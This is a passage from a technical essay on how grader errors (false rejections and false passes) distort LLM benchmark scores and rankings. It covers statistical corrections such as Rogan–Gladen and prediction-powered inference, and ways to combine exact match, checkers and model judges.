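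Simple counts of verdicts can reveal errors in judging even sooner. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge's first run on a very small model's trivia answers produced 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect". The researchers had read the answers and knew that some were wrong. The fault was in the code that read the judge's replies, which had mistaken "INCORRECT" for "CORRECT".

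One audit at the start of training is not enough, because the outputs keep changing. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy grader's reward alongside the training reward. Huang and colleagues recognised the problem near step 450 from a widening gap between these two rewards. Occasional correction may come too late. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader at every tenth step meant that training was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step.

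## How comparison errors change scores, and how criteria are combined

A benchmark usually reports one figure for each model, the share of its programs that the grader accepted. False rejections lower that figure and false passes raise it. A developer who knows both error rates can use simple arithmetic to work out how far off the figure is and whether a second criterion would help.

### From error rates to a reported score

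Suppose a share t of a model's outputs is correct, and the grader has a false rejection rate a and a false pass rate b. It accepts a share 1 − a of the correct outputs and a share b of the wrong ones, so it reports:

observed pass rate = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b

The table applies the formula to a model whose outputs are correct 40% of the time. The error rates are illustrative, though the middle row is close to GPT-4's results in the Bash study.

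| Grader | False rejections (a) | False passes (b) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% | 1% | 26.6% |
| Good judge | 9% | 1% | 37.0% |
| Lenient judge | 2% | 16% | 48.8% |

The strict and lenient graders report scores 22 points apart for the same outputs.

Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the model as well as the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel when t equals b ÷ (a + b). Models below that point score too high, and models above it score too low. For the lenient judge the point is 89%, so all but the best models score too high. For the strict grader it is about 3%, so nearly every model scores too low. Publishing both scores therefore gives readers a range that contains the true rate of most models.

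Errors also shrink the reported differences between models. If a and b are the same for two models, their reported gap is the true gap times 1 − a − b. Under the strict grader, a true lead of 10 points becomes a reported lead of 6.4.

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reported a similar result after testing models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The best and worst of five systems were 60.5 points apart on an automatic score that combined exact match with a measure of shared characters. The Olympiad's jury scored them 77 points apart, in the same order. The jury also marked the explanations, so comparison errors account for only part of the difference between the two gaps.

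### How formatting can reverse a ranking

Grading errors can shrink the gaps between models' scores without changing their ranking, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model. Suppose 50% of model A's outputs and 45% of model B's are correct, and the grader uses exact match and never passes a wrong output. Model A often prints a label before its answer, so the grader rejects 25% of its correct outputs but only 5% of model B's. Model A then scores 37.5% and model B 42.8%, which puts the weaker model ahead by about five points.

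Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, describe a case with multiple-choice questions. Their prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used like A, B, C and D. Mistral Large copied the example, answered in that series, and came last with a score of 58.2%. After the researchers reworded the prompt, it scored 83.9% and came first. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, had lost only 17 of 60,389 responses because of the original prompt.

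Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports a much larger correction. The leaderboard's old grader looked for the answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed closing sentence, and marked the answer wrong if it could not find that sentence. Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with a more capable program. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a box that the old grader could not read. Many models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

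Looser rules for extracting answers don't always raise scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same set of responses. A rule that required a marker before the answer found 1,159 correct answers, and one that took the last number in the response found 1,192. The loosest rule found only 720, because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic. A grader that searches program output for a number can make the same mistake if the program prints intermediate results.

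It is better to prevent such errors in the task itself. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, exact match rejected "the entire limb" because the stored answer was "entire_limb". Once the prompt listed the permitted answers, every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, though some of that gain may have come from the list making the questions easier. If the format has to stay open, a benchmark can publish, next to the score, the share of responses that followed the format, as *OpenTWBench* and *The IOL-AI Challenge* do.

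### Correcting a reported score

A developer who knows a and b can solve the score formula for t:

t = (observed pass rate − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For the good judge, this gives (0.370 − 0.01) ÷ 0.90, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges, together with a confidence interval.

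The interval is needed because a and b are themselves estimates, from outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the grader has judged n outputs and accepted a share p of them, and people have labelled another m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval extends on each side of the corrected score by:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] ÷ (1 − a − b)

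The three terms under the root are the uncertainties in the observed score, in a and in b. The division enlarges all three, so a grader barely better than chance produces an interval too wide to be useful.

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction. It subtracts the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest. Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 80 correct, while the lenient judge accepts 98 of them. The judge's rate is 9 percentage points too high, so if it passes 48.8% of the remaining outputs, the corrected score is 39.8%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

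The next table shows how precise each method would be with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, again at a true rate of 40%.

| Grader | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | ± 8.0 points | ± 5.7 points |
| Good judge | ± 4.5 points | ± 4.1 points |
| Lenient judge | ± 6.3 points | ± 5.3 points |

If the developer ignored the grader and reported the share of correct outputs among the 200 labelled ones, the margin would be ± 6.8 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wider margin than this for the strict grader. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tried there would have improved on the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini would have on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

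Having too few labels is therefore a common reason for the correction to fail. In one example, Lee and colleagues need only about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. But in that example the judge's false pass rate and the observed score are both 30%, so the correction reduces the score to zero, and they cut off the half of the interval that lies below zero. With the same judge and an observed score of 50%, the formula gives nearly 900 labels.

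Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being scored. If the developer had labelled equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, the lenient judge's pass rate would have been only 7 points too high in the sample, and the corrected score would have been 41.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error because it estimates a and b separately, but it assumes that both rates are the same for the labelled outputs as for the ones being scored.

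### When error rates differ between models

That assumption would save work, because a developer could label one model's outputs, estimate a and b, and use them to correct every other model's score.

Suppose the developer does this with the good judge, but a new model's wrong outputs are more convincing, so the judge accepts 11% of them instead of 1%. If the new model is right 40% of the time, its raw score is 43%. The correction, which still uses the old value of b, raises the score to 46.7%, so it goes from 3 points too high to 6.7 points too high.

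*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case among biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, as the judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (1 − a − b was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma first but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

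New versions of the same system cause a similar problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three models as judges of bug fixes by 35 coding agents, using the software's test results as the reference. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% from another. All three judges tended to accept more failed fixes from the more capable agents. Across 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the judges' estimate of the change in success rate was off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected each newer version's score using the older version's error rates, the average error rose to 19.5 points.

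Li's judges read the code changes without seeing them run, which is harder than comparing printed output. If two programs print only a number, the output contains little that could make one model's mistakes more convincing than another's. On such tasks, the judges' error rates probably differ less between the models they grade, but this still needs to be checked.

The safest remedy is to label some outputs from every model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a method in which people label a random sample of each agent's outputs, and every output has a known chance of selection. A statistical model predicts whether each output is correct, and the method uses the labels to adjust the average prediction. If a labelled output had a one-in-eight chance of selection, its prediction error counts eight times. In a partly simulated benchmark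 with four agents, using the same error rates for all agents never produced the right ranking in 250 runs, and one agent's score was off by 24.5 points on average. With random labelling, no agent's average error reached 0.3 points.

A developer shouldn't keep adding labels until the interval looks decisive, unless the method accounts for repeated checks. Ameur and colleagues recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after every output in 200 simulated runs. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the runs. The researchers give a wider interval that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

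Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, how many labels it is based on, whether models share those labels, and the judge's error rates with their uncertainty. A comparison of two models should also include how much the judge's quality differs between them. Readers could then tell when a lead of a few points is too small to trust.

### How errors add up over a test suite

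The calculations so far treat each output separately, but a program usually has to pass every test. If the grader wrongly rejects a share a of correct outputs, independently on each test, a correct program fails a suite of n tests with probability:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With the lenient judge's false rejection rate of a = 2% and 20 tests, the share of correct programs rejected is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This is almost as large as the share of correct outputs that the strict grader rejects. With 100 tests, 87% of correct programs would fail. To keep the share below 5% with 20 tests, the false rejection rate per output could be at most about 0.26%.

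If false passes are independent across tests, adding tests makes a faulty program less likely to pass them all, but only if it prints wrong output on several of them. With the lenient judge, a program that fails on a single rare input still has up to a 16% chance of passing, unless the new tests also trigger the fault.

A formatting difference that makes a correct program fail one test usually makes it fail every test. If such differences affect 2% of correct programs, the suite rejects that 2% whether it has 20 tests or 100.

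A developer can tell the two patterns apart by counting how many tests each program fails, using programs known to be correct. With 1,000 such programs and 20 tests each, independent errors at a 2% rate would leave about 270 programs with exactly one failed test, while the formatting error would leave 20 programs that fail every test. Rechecking programs that fail only one or two tests would recover most of the loss from independent errors, but to fix the formatting error, the developer has to change the criterion or the task.

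### Accepting on either verdict or requiring both

Two criteria can share the work in two basic ways. The grader can accept an output if either criterion accepts it, or only if both do. If their errors are independent, the rates combine as follows:

| Rule | False rejection rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | a₁ × a₂ | 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) |
| Accept only if both accept | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) | b₁ × b₂ |

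Here is what happens to the three graders from the first table, at a true rate of 40%:

| Combination | False rejections | False passes | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or lenient | 0.7% | 16.8% | 49.8% |
| Strict and lenient | 36.3% | 0.2% | 25.6% |
| Strict or good judge | 3.2% | 2.0% | 39.9% |

Accepting an output when either criterion passes it nearly eliminates false rejections, but the false passes of both criteria add up. Requiring both to pass it has the opposite effect. The score in the last row is close to the true 40% partly by luck, because false rejections lower it by a little over one point and false passes raise it by about the same amount.

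Real errors are rarely independent. A judge normally accepts an output identical to the reference, so "exact match or judge" often gives the same verdicts as the judge alone. In that case, the combination saves money without changing accuracy. It can still improve accuracy when the judge is weak. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in their study of mathematical answers that small judges sometimes reason themselves into rejecting a straightforward match, an error that applying rules first prevents.

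The grader can run exact match first and call the judge or checker only when exact match fails, as Zheng and colleagues do with their checkers. In the example, the strict grader accepts 26.6% of the outputs, so the judge has about a quarter less to do. If the model were right 90% of the time, the judge would have 59% less to do. The grader can also stop as soon as the judge or checker rejects an output, since the program has then failed. A program that is wrong on all 20 tests needs one call to the judge instead of 20.

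Running exact match before a checker can hide errors in the reference output. If the stored route in the route task used a road that doesn't exist, a program that printed the same route would pass by exact match before the checker could detect the error. The developer can prevent this by running the checker once on every reference output.

The condition for applying the second criterion can also bias scores. For a time, *OpenTWBench* applied a strict rule to responses with a boxed answer and a lenient pattern search to the rest, so models that ignored the required boxed format were graded more leniently. One model that used the box on 6% of questions ranked two places above another that used it on 95%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues applied the strict rule to every response, 185 of the 215 published scores changed. A grader avoids this bias if it sends every rejected output to the second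 criterion, whatever the output's format.

**Rules for numbers, then a judge for wording.** An output must meet both criteria. In the averaging exercise, the judge would receive only outputs that contain a number in the permitted range. The rule would reject the output ending in 74.38 but pass "The average of 74.33 numbers is 3", so the judge would have to detect that the numbers are swapped.

Checking numbers in code before using the lenient judge is one of the few changes that reduce both the cost of judging and the larger error, false passes. Suppose the code rejects the 80% of wrong outputs that have a wrong number, along with 1% of the correct outputs because it fails to find the number. The judge then grades the rest, about half of all outputs. If it is no more lenient with the remaining wrong outputs than with the others, the overall false pass rate falls from 16% to 3.2%. False rejections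 rise from 2% to 3%, and the reported score falls from 48.8% to 40.7%.

**Several judges.** Requiring several judges to agree may be little stricter than using the strictest one alone. *OpenTWBench* accepted new questions only when all three of its judges approved them. Two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw, and the third approved 36%, so the third in effect decided alone. Ameur and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge moves each verdict further towards the one the judge already favours. If a judge accepts a certain wrong output 60% of the time, a majority of three independent runs accepts it 64.8% of the time.

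### Matching the criterion to the output

The choice of criterion depends first on what a correct output can look like, so the table below lists criteria by kind of output.

Auditing has to cover both false failures and false passes. False passes are easier to miss because students will complain when a correct program fails, but nobody complains when a wrong one passes. Huang, Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they filtered out exam questions that depended on a missing picture. They could see which questions the filter had wrongly removed, but they had to review all 148 subjects again to find the ones it had missed. They withdrew another 2,180 questions as a result.

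Rejected outputs also need sorting by cause. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can fill in structured records, found that exact match counted invented facts and harmless rewording as the same failure. In one record, a model changed an age range of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35". Dropping "years" was harmless, but the lower age was wrong.

| Kind of output | Criterion | Main error to expect | How to audit it |
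|---|---|---|---|
| Single value, such as a whole number or one word | Exact match of tokens | False rejection of extra text or a different case | Read a sample of rejected outputs and count those with the right value |
| Floating-point numbers | Numeric tolerance, with an unrounded reference | False pass when the tolerance is loose for small answers | Submit values just inside and outside the tolerance, and a program that always prints 0 |
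| Fixed layout, such as a calendar or a table | Line-by-line match that keeps leading spaces | False rejection over a harmless space | Sort rejected outputs into wrong values, wrong positions and harmless differences |
| Any valid construction, such as a route or a schedule | Checker that tests every constraint | False pass when the checker omits a constraint | Submit outputs that each break one constraint, and correct solutions by several people |
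| Free wording | Rules for numbers and required items, then a model judge | False pass when the judge overlooks an omission or a wrong relation | Label a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs from each model, and plant known faults |
| Random output, such as a shuffled deck | Checker for validity, then a statistical test over many runs | False pass when the sample is too small to reveal a bias | Run a fair program and a slightly biased one many times and count the verdicts |
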